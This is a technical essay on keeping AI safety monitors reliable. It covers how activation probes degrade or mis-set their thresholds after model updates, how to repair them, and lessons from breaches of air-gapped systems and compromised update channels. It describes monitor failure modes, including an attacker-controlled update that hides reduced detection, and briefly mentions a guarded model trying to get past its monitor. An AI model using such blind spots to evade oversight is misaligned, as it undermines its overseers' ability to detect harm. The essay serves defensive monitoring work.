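Here x is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. The probe flags the prompt if the score reaches a threshold T. Training sets w and b so that harmful prompts tend to score high, but the weights only reflect which combinations of activations accompany harmful prompts in one model.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, changes the guarded model's weights, so the same prompt produces a different x. The probe's w, b and T do not change. The updated model may distinguish harmful from harmless prompts as well as before, but the difference may now lie along a direction that the probe detects poorly.

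*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured this damage. It covered two open models, four kinds of probe, twelve kinds of update and six layers, with five training runs for each probe, which gave 2,520 completed test cells. Its main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

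Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, caused a large drop in only about 2% of cells. Fine-tuning caused a large drop in 43%, and in 54% when developers fine-tuned an already quantised model. After fine-tuning, about one cell in seven had an AUC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable. No cell fell that low after quantisation. This is probably because quantisation is designed to preserve a model's behaviour, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it.

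The kind of probe mattered nearly as much. Probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cells, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes that separate requests a model should refuse from similar-looking safe ones in only 8%. Some of the fine-tuning dealt with personal information, which may partly explain why those probes had large drops most often. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. In most cases, the model still contained the information, but in a form the old probe could no longer read as well. Both models are small by current standards, at about 2 and 7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to frontier models.

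Duan also trained a predictor to guess which probes would fail, using only information available before the update. An owner who rechecked the 30% of cells it rated riskiest would have found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than with simpler methods. The predictor could be useful where every visit to an isolated machine has to be booked, although it can't replace the check.

### How a good ranking can hide a bad threshold

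AUC compares scores with one another and ignores the threshold, so it can stay the same while the monitor's operating point moves. In the invented example below, the probe flags any prompt that scores 7 or more, and an update to the guarded model raises every score by 3.

| Prompt | Score before | Flagged before | Score after | Flagged after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless 1 | 1 | No | 4 | No |
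| Harmless 2 | 3 | No | 6 | No |
| Harmless 3 | 5 | No | 8 | Yes |
| Harmless 4 | 6 | No | 9 | Yes |
| Harmful 1 | 4 | No | 7 | Yes |
| Harmful 2 | 8 | Yes | 11 | Yes |
| Harmful 3 | 9 | Yes | 12 | Yes |

The order of the prompts has not changed. The harmful prompt scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairings of a harmful prompt with a harmless one, so AUC is 0.83 both before and after. But the probe used to flag none of the four harmless prompts and now flags two. Raising the threshold to 10 would restore the original results.

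Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found the same effect in real models. They trained a probe on the base version of the open model Mistral-7B, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and ran it unchanged on the chat version. The false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

Detection also rose, from 40% to 79% of harmful prompts, because scores had risen for harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. But reviewers would have to sort through more false alarms for each genuine one. If there were one harmful prompt for every 1,000 harmless ones, about one alarm in 27 would be genuine before the update and about one in 192 after it.

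A low false-alarm target is fragile because the threshold sits in the thin upper tail of the harmless scores. If those scores roughly follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-alarm rate is

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A 1% target puts T about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean rises by only 0.3 standard deviations, the rate doubles to about 2%, and a rise of 1.3 takes it to about 15%. Real updates change the spread of the scores as well as their mean. In 63 test cases, the two changes together accounted for the movement in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 about 90% of the time, against 73% for the change in mean alone.

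Scores can also move down. When Mistral's developers upgraded their chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2, a frozen probe's detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. False alarms fell by about 95%. An owner would probably notice a sharp rise in alarms, but could easily mistake a drop like this for good news.

It is less certain how often updates do this. Shire and Kim made nine comparisons, mostly between a base model and its chat version, and the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of them. Few owners make that change while a monitor is in use. In nine further comparisons, mostly between successive versions or training stages of chat models, the rate at least doubled in two and more than halved in one. The researchers also presented the prompts differently in the two sets, so the difference in results may not be due only to the kind of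 update. Four comparisons in the second set were upgrades from one released chat model to the next, and two of those changed the rate by a factor of two or more. Four upgrades are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the results justify a check after every upgrade.

Safety training of the guarded model can itself move the probe's false-alarm rate away from its target. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the same base model on general instructions and, separately, on safety examples. Safety training pushed the false-alarm rate more than five times as far from its target as general instruction training did, on a logarithmic scale. They suspect that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful, but they have not shown this to be the cause, and each result comes from one training run.

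None of the 18 probes in the main comparisons had gone stale by Duan's AUC criteria. A better check is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and count how many the probe flags. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this count identified 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while a check on AUC identified 2%. The count also correctly cleared 89% of the other cases.

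### Realign the activations or reset the threshold?

Duan seems to disagree with Shire and Kim about how to repair a stale probe. Duan favours realignment, which needs no labels. The owner runs the same prompts through the old and new versions of the guarded model and records a list of activations from each version for every prompt. The owner then fits a matrix A that turns the new lists into approximations of the old ones. The unchanged probe then reads Ax instead of x, where x is a list of activations from the new version.

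Duan tested this in 216 cases. The probe needed repair in 111 of them, and realignment succeeded every time. The test was lenient, requiring the repair only to recover half of the lost AUC or bring AUC above 0.70, but the results were often much better. Probes for personal information, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, against 0.855 before the updates. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that activations from different prompts were matched, the repair failed badly, which is good evidence that the matrix had captured a real correspondence between the two versions.

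Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the matrix. Ridge regression, which fits each number separately and shrinks uncertain estimates, left the false-alarm rate wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. Procrustes, which allows only rotations and reflections, did so in 13 of the 27. AUC was high both before and after the repair.

The two findings are compatible because Duan studied ranking where it had deteriorated, while Shire and Kim studied the false-alarm rate where ranking was intact. Realignment can restore a lost ranking, but the old threshold may not suit the realigned scores.

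Resetting the threshold is simpler. The owner runs 1,000 trusted harmless prompts through the updated model and picks a new T that 1% of them reach. In all nine cases where Shire and Kim tested this, the average false-alarm rate returned to within about 4% of its target. But resetting does not restore detection to its original level. After the Mistral update that caused 15% false alarms, the probe with its reset threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% originally. Resetting also cannot fix a probe that no longer reliably ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, because no threshold separates scores that overlap too much.

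With 1,000 reference prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends on about ten high-scoring prompts, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. The prompts also have to resemble the harmless traffic the monitor receives. The stored prompts need protection, because corrupting even 1% of them can make the reset monitor miss almost everything it should catch.

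Shire and Kim tried updating the threshold with unlabelled live traffic instead of trusted prompts, keeping it at the same rank among recent scores. This repair worked badly when attacks increased. As the share of harmful prompts in the traffic rose from 1% to 5%, the extra harmful prompts pushed the threshold up, and on one dataset the probe then caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

The evidence supports checking the ranking and the false-alarm rate separately. If the ranking has worsened, the owner should realign or retrain the probe. The owner should remeasure the threshold in either case.

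### Why some probes carry over

Several studies find that probes still work surprisingly well after the model changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model made by training the base on another model's worked answers. AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

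Part of the reason is that a linear probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector w, so activations can move a long way at right angles to w without affecting the score. If rotation were the only source of loss and the two groups of prompts formed round clouds, a probe would keep a share cos θ of the available separation after a rotation of θ, or 82% to 86% for the reasoning models. The probes kept 88% to 98%, which suggests that some of the rotation was in directions that do not affect their scores.

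The two studies overlap less than their titles suggest, so this result may not conflict with Duan's large drops. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless requests contain alarming words. Duan used the same set for the refusal probes, which were the most robust of the four kinds and had large drops in only 8% of cells. Neither result gives much evidence of how a probe for personal information would perform in the other study.

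Thresholds were less stable even here. At their default setting, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Tsatsos also chose a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of those in another collection. The guarded model was the same in that test, so the drop came from the change in prompts.

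Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between models that do not share a common ancestor. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through pairs of models from four families and used the results to fit a rotation from one model's activations to the other's. When the label depended on the prompt itself, such as whether a request was unsafe, the transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC of a probe trained on the new model. The probes did worse at predicting whether a model would change its answer to please the user. Two models can behave differently on the same prompt, so a label that is right for one may be wrong for the other.

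Their work also suggests a possible reason for the trouble with ridge regression. More flexible maps matched the 600 sentences better than a rotation did, but transferred the probes less well. Ridge regression strongly compressed the directions in which ordinary text varies little, and those directions contained some of the information the probes needed. Shire and Kim worked with successive versions of one model, so this explanation may not apply to their results.

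Alpman and Altun found that the choice of harmless prompts used to set a threshold mattered more than whether the probes were transferred. A threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, set on harmless prompts from the wrong domain, gave 31% with transferred probes and 27% with probes trained directly on the new model. With harmless prompts from the right domain, both kinds of probe gave about 5% false alarms, and the transferred probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for the directly trained probes.

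Another approach is to design the probe to keep working when the model changes. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by how close its activations are to those of a few hundred fixed reference prompts, called anchors. When the model changes, the owner runs the anchors through the new model once, without labels, and keeps the same probe. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUC above chance, and anchored probes also withstood fine-tuning better than ordinary ones. But some transfers failed completely. A probe for predicting whether a mathematical answer would be correct scored 0.52 on one new model, barely better than guessing, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.79. An owner without labelled examples would have had no direct way to notice this failure.

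### Combining probes with text classifiers

A text classifier avoids these problems because it reads words, which mean the same thing even if its owner replaces the guarded model. It can still become inaccurate when the new model writes in an unfamiliar way, or when threats change, as happened with Sangfor's guardrail. It also costs more to run than a probe, because it is a separate model that has to process everything again, while a probe reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes match or beat language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

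Anthropic's production design, which Cunningham and colleagues built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses both a linear probe and a separate text classifier. The probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the classifier. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious vulnerability.

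Part of the benefit comes from the probe's independence from the text classifiers. On a set of attempted attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. This is valuable because language models often make the same mistakes. The probe is only partly independent, though, because it and the classifiers learned from the same kind of training data.

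That diversity ties the monitor's maintenance to updates of the guarded model. A new version of Claude has new activations, so the probe needs at least a check, even if the text classifier can stay as it is. The text classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe passes on. If an update lowered the probe's scores, as happened with Mistral's chat model, many harmful exchanges would never reach the text classifier. Higher scores would instead give the text classifier much more traffic to process. To detect missed exchanges, an owner could also send the text classifier a small random sample of those that the probe considers harmless. A rise in the number of harmful exchanges it finds there would suggest that the probe is out of date.

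### What each repair must bring across the boundary

For an isolated monitor, the best repair is partly a question of what the owner can get to it.

| Repair | What it corrects | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reset the threshold | A false-alarm rate that has moved | The updated model's activations on trusted harmless prompts |
| Realign the activations | A ranking damaged by an update | Activations from the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts |
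| Retrain the probe | A ranking damaged by an update, or a new threat | The updated model's activations on labelled prompts |
| Retrain a text classifier | A new threat | Labelled examples of the threat, usually found in live traffic, and then new weights |

A repair needs new activations from the guarded model on chosen prompts, not just the activations the probe receives in normal service. Someone has to feed the model those prompts, which a monitor that can only receive data cannot do. Realignment also needs activations from the old model, so the owner has to save them before retiring that model.

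These repairs rely on measurements taken from the system the monitor is supposed to check. Shire and Kim examined the case where an attacker controls the update to the guarded model. In some trials, the attacker reduced the probe's detection of one category of harm while both AUC and the estimated false-alarm rate looked normal. A held-out set of labelled harmful prompts revealed the loss. Harmless prompts can show that a monitor has started to flag too much, but checking directly for missed harms requires harmful prompts.

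The owner can store labeled harmful and harmless prompts with the monitor before sealing it. These labels stay correct when the guarded model changes, because a request that was harmful last month is still harmful now, so the monitor needs no new facts from outside. The stored prompts do need occasional updates, because a threshold set on last year's harmless questions may not suit this year's users.

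Nobody can label a new threat in advance. Someone has to notice it, usually in live traffic, and decide what counts as harmful. Either the traffic has to leave the isolated area or analysts have to go in, and the corrected weights then have to come back. Sangfor's guardrail needed 14 such updates in two months. Behind an air gap, someone would have to carry new weights across about every four days.

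## How have isolated systems been reached?

In the best-documented cases, intruders and stray malware reached isolated systems through a path that somebody had opened for ordinary work. The path was a consultant's network line at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, probably a removable drive at the Natanz enrichment plant in Iran, and the connection engineers used to reprogram the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. An air-gapped AI monitor that needs new weights every few days would depend on similar paths.

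### Davis-Besse, 2003

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help, spread around the world. It infected servers running a Microsoft database program, and these servers sent out so many copies that networks clogged. According to HITBSecNews' *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003), staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio believed that a firewall protected their network.

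The firewall's rules would have stopped the worm, but it bypassed the firewall, according to an information notice from the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 2003). A consultant who supplied software to the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had a dedicated line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's company, then travelled down the line into FirstEnergy's corporate network and from there into the plant's network.

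Computers at the plant began to slow down that morning. At 4:50 p.m. the operators lost the safety parameter display system for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and at 5:13 p.m. they lost the plant process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Operators use both systems to follow pressure and temperature during an accident, according to CBS News' *Nuke Plants Get Internet Warning*. The display is a limited monitor, since it gives people information but cannot stop anything itself.

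The outage put nobody in danger. The plant had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the reactor's head, and the reactor contained no fuel. The worm did not affect the control and protection functions. The display's analogue backup kept working because it did not depend on the clogged network. CyberWarfare Cyberguerre (2012), a security blog, adds that technicians could still read the sensors at the equipment itself, though this took longer.

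The NRC said that neither of the lost systems affects the safe operation of a plant. Markey (2003), a member of Congress, replied in a letter to the agency's chairman that "future computer worms will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants". He pointed out that the display was a response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where monitoring equipment had failed, and asked what would have happened if the reactor had been running. Both had a point, since the automatic protections would probably have worked in an accident that evening, but the operators would have had to manage it with slower instruments.

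Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 10 July 2002, 199 days before the infection, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. The NRC lists this and the consultant's line as separate causes, and does not say that one led to the other. They could be connected, because people who think nothing can reach their servers have little reason to follow announcements of flaws in them. If confidence in the firewall was the reason nobody patched the server, then the firewall and patching were not independent protections, and the plant was relying on the firewall alone.

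The engineers also missed a more direct warning. In February 2002 the NRC had issued a security order that alerted plant owners to outside connections that bypass their protections. FirstEnergy's information technology staff handled the order but never passed it on to the plant's computer engineers. The organisational isolation between the two groups kept the engineers from getting information they needed.

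Other plants learned of the incident late. CyberWarfare Cyberguerre reports that plants had to notify the NRC only if the display was out for more than eight hours. An NRC spokesman told CBS News that the agency had heard about it "through the grapevine". The NRC issued its notice seven months after the infection. *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003) reported that this was the agency's first public acknowledgement of the incident. A rule based on the length of an outage makes sense for judging harm at one plant, but it is a poor way to find out that a hundred others may have the same vulnerability.

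FirstEnergy's corrective actions improved both isolation and updating, and the NRC suggested them to other owners. The company required its network staff to document every external connection. It installed a firewall between the plant and corporate networks and began filtering the plant's incoming traffic to the corporate standard. It also set up a process for engineers to review new patches and install them within an acceptable time.

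The repair made sensible use of isolation. Slammer existed only in a server's working memory, so shutting the server down removed it. Staff then kept the server off the site network until they had installed the patch, and then reconnected it. Markey asked whether they could have done this safely with the reactor running. The same question applies to any monitor that has to go offline for repair while the system it guards keeps running.

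### Stuxnet, 2010

A cable connected Davis-Besse's supposedly isolated network to the outside. At Natanz, by most accounts, the control network had no connection to the internet. But people still had to bring files in and program the controllers, and their removable drives and computers linked the plant to the outside from time to time.

VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. Analysts have since studied its code in detail, so its capabilities are well established. It could travel on removable drives and then spread between computers on an internal network. It did little on computers that lacked the Siemens industrial software and equipment it targeted. Where it found them, it changed the controllers' instructions and showed the operators normal readings. The security company Symantec counted more than 100,000 infected computers by the end of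 September 2010, over 60,000 of them in Iran.

Much of what people say about Natanz itself is inference or depends on press reports:

- Stuxnet reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges there, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The figure is an estimate.
- Nobody has publicly established who carried the worm in, or whether that person knew. Its versions targeted five Iranian organisations. This would fit a route through companies whose staff did maintenance at the plant, but it doesn't rule out others.
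- Several news organisations attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. Neither government has openly admitted responsibility.
- In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that the worm got out through maintenance work too. An engineer's computer picked it up while connected to the centrifuges, and the worm spread further when the engineer later went online at home.

According to the same report, the worm escaped because of a programming error in an updated version. The attackers released at least three versions between June 2009 and April 2010. Like the developers of an isolated monitor, they needed to change software behind an air gap, where they could not easily watch it run, and a faulty update seems to have ended their secrecy.

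The false readings matter more for monitor design than the drive does. Stuxnet hid the machines' abnormal behaviour so that the system would not shut down. A monitor in a locked room with no network connection would have detected nothing wrong if its readings came through the infected controllers. It would have needed its own sensors on the machines to detect the damage. An AI monitor is in a similar position when it relies on an agent's log of its own actions, and in a better one when it intercepts the actions themselves.

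Iran has not published an investigation comparable to the NRC's notice, so the closest official lessons come from guidance that governments issued on the same carriers after the TRITON attack of 2017. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) relayed the manufacturer's advice to scan every CD and USB drive before using it on a safety network, and to clean any laptop that has been on another network before connecting it.

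### TRITON, 2017

TRITON is malware that intruders used against a safety instrumented system (SIS) at the Saudi plant. It targeted the Triconex safety controller, made by the French company Schneider Electric. Unlike Stuxnet, which had tampered with the equipment that runs a process, TRITON attacked the system that keeps the process safe.

Like Peterson and Diaz, the industrial security company Dragos warns in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that an SIS may have connections its operators don't know about. Dragos left open how the intruders first got in. To use the malware, the intruders needed control of a computer that could communicate with the safety controllers, and they evidently had it.

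The controller also has a physical key switch that should have blocked the attackers. In the Run position, the controller still reads sensors and can shut the plant down, but nobody can change its program over the network. The switch therefore isolates the update channel without interrupting monitoring. To change the program, an engineer has to walk to the cabinet and turn the key to the Program position. At the Saudi plant, someone had left the key in that position while the plant was operating.

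The malware caused two shutdowns. In June 2017 the safety system tripped and stopped the plant for a time, and people blamed a mechanical problem. It tripped again in August, and an investigation found the malware. Nobody was hurt. The safety system failed closed, as its designers intended, but the owner did not recognize the first shutdown as a warning until after the second, two months later.

Dragos reported in December 2017 that the malware did not depend on any inherent flaw in Schneider's products, but later accounts describe a previously unknown one. The intruders' purpose is also uncertain. Many commentators describe TRITON as the first malware built to kill people by disabling safety equipment. Dragos thought an attack like this was more likely to be aimed at a shutdown, because causing physical damage takes much more knowledge of the particular plant. According to the US government's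 analysis, which the Canadian Centre quotes, a degraded safety system does not make a working process malfunction. The serious danger would come from a second attack, on the process itself, while the safety system was degraded.

A Triconex controller has three processor modules that run the same program and vote on each output. If one module's output differs from the other two, the controller takes that module out of service. This works well against a random fault in one module, but it does not replace the key, because if an intruder installs the same altered program in all three modules, their outputs will match.

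Schneider's advice, which the Canadian Centre passed on, treats the key as something that people will forget. Owners should:

- keep the controllers in locked cabinets and never leave them in the Program position;
- remove the key and store it securely;
- set the operators' screens to show an alarm whenever the switch is in the Program position;
- lock up the terminals that run the programming software, and connect them only to the safety network.

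The locked cabinet limits who can turn the key, but it can't stop an authorised engineer from turning it for a good reason and then forgetting to turn it back. The alarm lets somebody else notice when this happens.

The key protects more when it is needed less often. Suppose engineers reprogram a controller four times a year, and each job takes two hours. If they always turn the key back, the update channel is open for 8 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.1% of the time. An AI monitor updated as often as Sangfor's guardrail, about 84 times a year, would have its channel open for 168 hours, or about 2% of the time, if each update also took two hours. That is still far better than leaving it open all year. These percentages slightly overstate the key's protection, though, because an intruder who already controls the engineer's computer can wait for the next job. While the switch is in the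 Program position, the key gives the controller no way to distinguish the intruder's changes from the engineer's.

The same controllers show another way that access meant for repair becomes a route for attack. Older models had built-in accounts that owners could not remove. Dragos calls such accounts vital for getting control of a device in an emergency, but poor for security. Schneider removed them from newer models and added mutual authentication between the controllers and the computers that connect to them. The Saudi plant had an older model. CISA's *Schneider Electric Triconex TriStation and Tricon Communication Module* lists five flaws in old versions of these products and dates the fixes to between 2009 and 2015. CISA knew of no public tools for attacking those flaws, so they may have played no part in TRITON. But anyone still using the old versions in 2017 was running a safety system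 with known flaws for which fixes were available, much as Davis-Besse had run an unpatched server.

Dragos also describes an option between an open connection and complete disconnection. The owner can put the controllers and their programming computer behind a firewall that lets data out but blocks access to the programming functions. Engineers then have to go to that computer in person to make a change. Dragos considers this acceptable because safety programs seldom change, but a learned monitor may change more often.

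### Which routes recur?

Three famous cases can't show which routes are common. The broadest public survey, by the security company ESET (2021), compared every publicly known set of malware tools built to operate across an air gap. It found 17 from a 15-year period. All 17 ran on Windows, used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and did some form of spying. At least one also carried out sabotage.

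In most of these campaigns, the attackers infected an internet-connected computer in the same organisation and waited for someone to plug in a USB drive. The malware copied itself to the drive, and an employee unknowingly carried it to the isolated network. In fewer cases, there was no connected computer, and the attackers apparently had a collaborator on site.

Air gaps also limited what the malware could do once inside. About half of the 17 only sent information out to the attackers. Those attackers could not issue new commands or update their tools, so they had to decide in advance what to steal. The others could receive instructions by USB drive, but most supported only a few commands.

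ESET's survey counted only malware with a hidden, offline way of communicating between an isolated system and the attacker. This excludes Slammer and TRITON, which both travelled over network connections. The finding that every case involved a USB drive therefore applies to networks that really are isolated. The survey didn't measure how many supposedly isolated networks have a forgotten cable connecting them to other networks, which may well be the more common problem.

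The count is also probably too low. Security companies discover much of the malware they know about through reports that their products send automatically, and products on an isolated network send none. Several of the 17 had been active for years before anyone exposed them.

Laboratory researchers can also make an already infected computer leak data through faint physical signals. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a recent example. However, ESET's survey found no confirmed use of such methods in a real attack.

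Cases since the survey fit the same pattern. ESET (2024) reported that a group it calls GoldenJackal had targeted isolated systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus since at least August 2019, and had attacked a government organisation in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that the group used USB drives to reach isolated systems. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler found in December 2025 and links to North Korea. That campaign also relied on removable media, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*.

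A Japanese case reported in 2026 is less dramatic and probably more typical. The army banned personal USB drives, but during the response to the 2024 Noto earthquake, staff at a regional headquarters registered one that a member had brought in. From April 2024 they used it on systems including some that were cut off from the internet, and they skipped the virus scan that the rules required at every use. Nobody detected malware on the drive until February 2025. 三村 (2026), reporting the army's findings in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず*, writes that investigators could not determine where the drive came from. The defence ministry described the malware as an old type that only copies itself, and found no sign that it had spread or that any data had leaked. A newspaper called the malware Chinese, but the ministry has not confirmed this.

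Japan's army had the right two rules for USB drives, but staff broke both. It has since decided to record where each drive comes from and to enforce scanning of the drives. The government also announced a nationwide survey of USB use by local authorities (Nakanishi, 2026, *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident*).

One of those authorities, Mie prefecture, provided a rare denominator. It checked more than 10,000 USB drives that its offices used for work and found malware on 47, according to 林 (2026), in *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知 陸自の報道受け1万個超を一斉調査*. All of it was old and inactive, and it had done no harm. The rate is a little under one drive in 200. If someone updated an isolated monitor 84 times a year, each time with a drive picked at random from a stock like that, the chance of using at least one infected drive during the year would be up to

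1 − (1 − 0.0047)^84 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. Nobody should choose drives this way, and most of that malware would do nothing to a modern machine. But the calculation shows how a small risk per crossing adds up when crossings are frequent. A few new drives, bought through a known supplier and kept for this one job, would remove most of it.

### Are air gaps worth having?

Air gaps are still useful, even though these cases show that determined attackers have sometimes crossed them. Slammer spread by picking internet addresses at random, and nobody aimed it at Davis-Besse. A real air gap would have kept it out, along with any other malware that needs a network to spread.

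The attackers who remain a threat to isolated systems are few and well equipped. ESET attributes all 17 sets of tools to advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods, usually with a government behind them. Stuxnet was apparently in development by 2005, five years before its discovery, and used four previously unknown flaws. TRITON's developers had to build a tool for one type of controller, and Dragos judged that adapting it to another site would take much more work, even if that site used the same equipment. They also twice triggered the system they were trying to subvert.

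The 17 known cases in 15 years are limited evidence that such intrusions are rare, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed or how many isolated networks exist. The fact that only states attack this way is also not very reassuring for the owner of an important AI monitor, who may be the kind of target that interests a government.

An air gap also protects a monitor less from the guarded model than from outsiders, because the monitor still has to read what that model produces. None of the three cases involved a guarded model trying to get past its monitor, so they provide little evidence about how well isolation would work against one.

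The cases support a fairly specific set of habits for people who move data in and out of isolated systems. In announcing its survey, ESET (2021) recommends removing or disabling USB ports wherever possible, cleaning every drive before it goes into an isolated machine, and preventing programs from running directly from a drive. The survey found that more than three quarters of the tools relied on one of two Windows features to run from a drive. Over ten years, Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws connected with one of those features. An isolated machine without those patches would have been open to attacks that an up-to-date one resisted. SecurityWeek's list of defences drawn from the survey therefore includes keeping isolated systems updated at all times.

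Following that advice can itself expose a machine, because the patch that protects it against infected drives will often arrive on a drive. The owner can reduce the risk by using a separate computer to scan each drive before it reaches the isolated machine, but scanners mostly detect known malware. Scanning also helps little if the update itself is harmful, as can happen when an intruder has compromised the vendor.

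## What happens when the update channel is compromised?

An intruder who controls an update channel can get a device to install a harmful change as if it were a routine update. The device may follow its procedure correctly and still end up with altered software, because most of the channel is outside the device. Since 2017 this has happened to users of an accounting program, a computer maker's update tool, a network monitoring product and several security tools.

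### From author to device

An update passes through five stages. People write the source, which for a learned monitor includes training data as well as code. A build machine turns the source into a file that the device can run. A person or, more often, an automated service signs the file with a secret key. The file then reaches the device through a server or on a removable disk, and a program on the device checks and installs it.

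| Stage | What an intruder there could change | What the device could still detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | The code, rules or training data | Nothing, since every later stage is genuine |
| Build | The finished file, leaving the source clean | Nothing alone, though a second build elsewhere would not match |
| Signing | Any file at all, by giving it a genuine signature | Nothing alone, though the file might be missing from a public list of releases |
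| Distribution | The file on offer, or whether any file arrives | A replaced file, if the device checks signatures |
| Installation | The checks themselves | Nothing reliable, so someone has to inspect the device from outside |

Signatures mainly protect the distribution stage. A file's hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The vendor signs the hash of the finished file, and the device checks that signature against the hash of whatever file it receives.

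If an intruder swaps f for another file f′ on the download server, H(f′) differs from H(f) and the check fails. But if the intruder swaps the file before the vendor signs it, the vendor computes s from H(f′) and the check succeeds. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key signed exactly this file, but not that the signer knew what it contained.

### NotPetya, ASUS and SolarWinds

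M.E.Doc was the most popular accounting software in Ukraine, according to Fortune's *Police Seize Servers of Ukrainian Software Firm Suspected of Malware Attack* (2017). On 27 June 2017 intruders used it to spread NotPetya, malware that looked like an extortion scheme but mainly destroyed data. Cisco Talos, a security research group that investigated the attack, reported that Ukraine's cyber police had confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine. About 80% of the affected systems were Ukrainian, but the malware also hit multinationals such as Maersk, Merck and FedEx. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work on cyber operations, records that Ukraine, the United States and Britain all attributed the attack to Russia.

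The intruders compromised at least two stages of M.E.Doc's update channel. Earlier that year, they had added their own code to one of the program's modules, which customers then received as an update, SecurityWeek reported. They also used stolen credentials to take control of the vendor's update server, according to Cisco Talos.

ESET's blog WeLiveSecurity (2017) explained that the altered module sent information out and received instructions through the program's regular update checks. A firewall open only to the vendor's update server would have let this traffic through. The owner of an isolated monitor might well write the same rule, which would leave the monitor exposed to anyone who took over that server.

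ASUS Live Update, a tool used only for updating, comes preinstalled on many ASUS computers and delivers drivers and firmware. Between June and November 2018, intruders used the company's servers to distribute an altered version. The security company Kaspersky discovered the attack in January 2019, and ASUS confirmed the breach on 26 March, according to eWeek's *Asus Confirms Attack Against Update Tool That Exposed Users to Risk* (2019).

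Estimates of the number of computers affected differ widely. CERT-EU's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), an advisory from the European Union's computer emergency team, put it at around 500,000. CNCF's *ShadowHammer*, an entry in a software foundation's catalogue of such attacks, gives more than 57,000 among Kaspersky's own users and possibly over a million in total. ASUS spoke of "a small number of devices" in a statement printed in PC Gamer's *Asus downplays reach of Live Update hack*. The company may have been counting only the intended victims, since the malware targeted about 660 specific machines and did little on the rest.

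*Asus Updates Security Following Operation ShadowHammer Attack* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the altered tool in the ShadowHammer attack was the same size as the official one, came from ASUS's servers and had a genuine ASUS signature. ASUS described an attack on its update servers, but control of a download server does not by itself let an intruder sign new files, because the server stores files that the vendor has already signed. The intruders must also have reached the signing key, the service that uses it or the files waiting to be signed. ASUS later reorganised its signing certificates into tiers.

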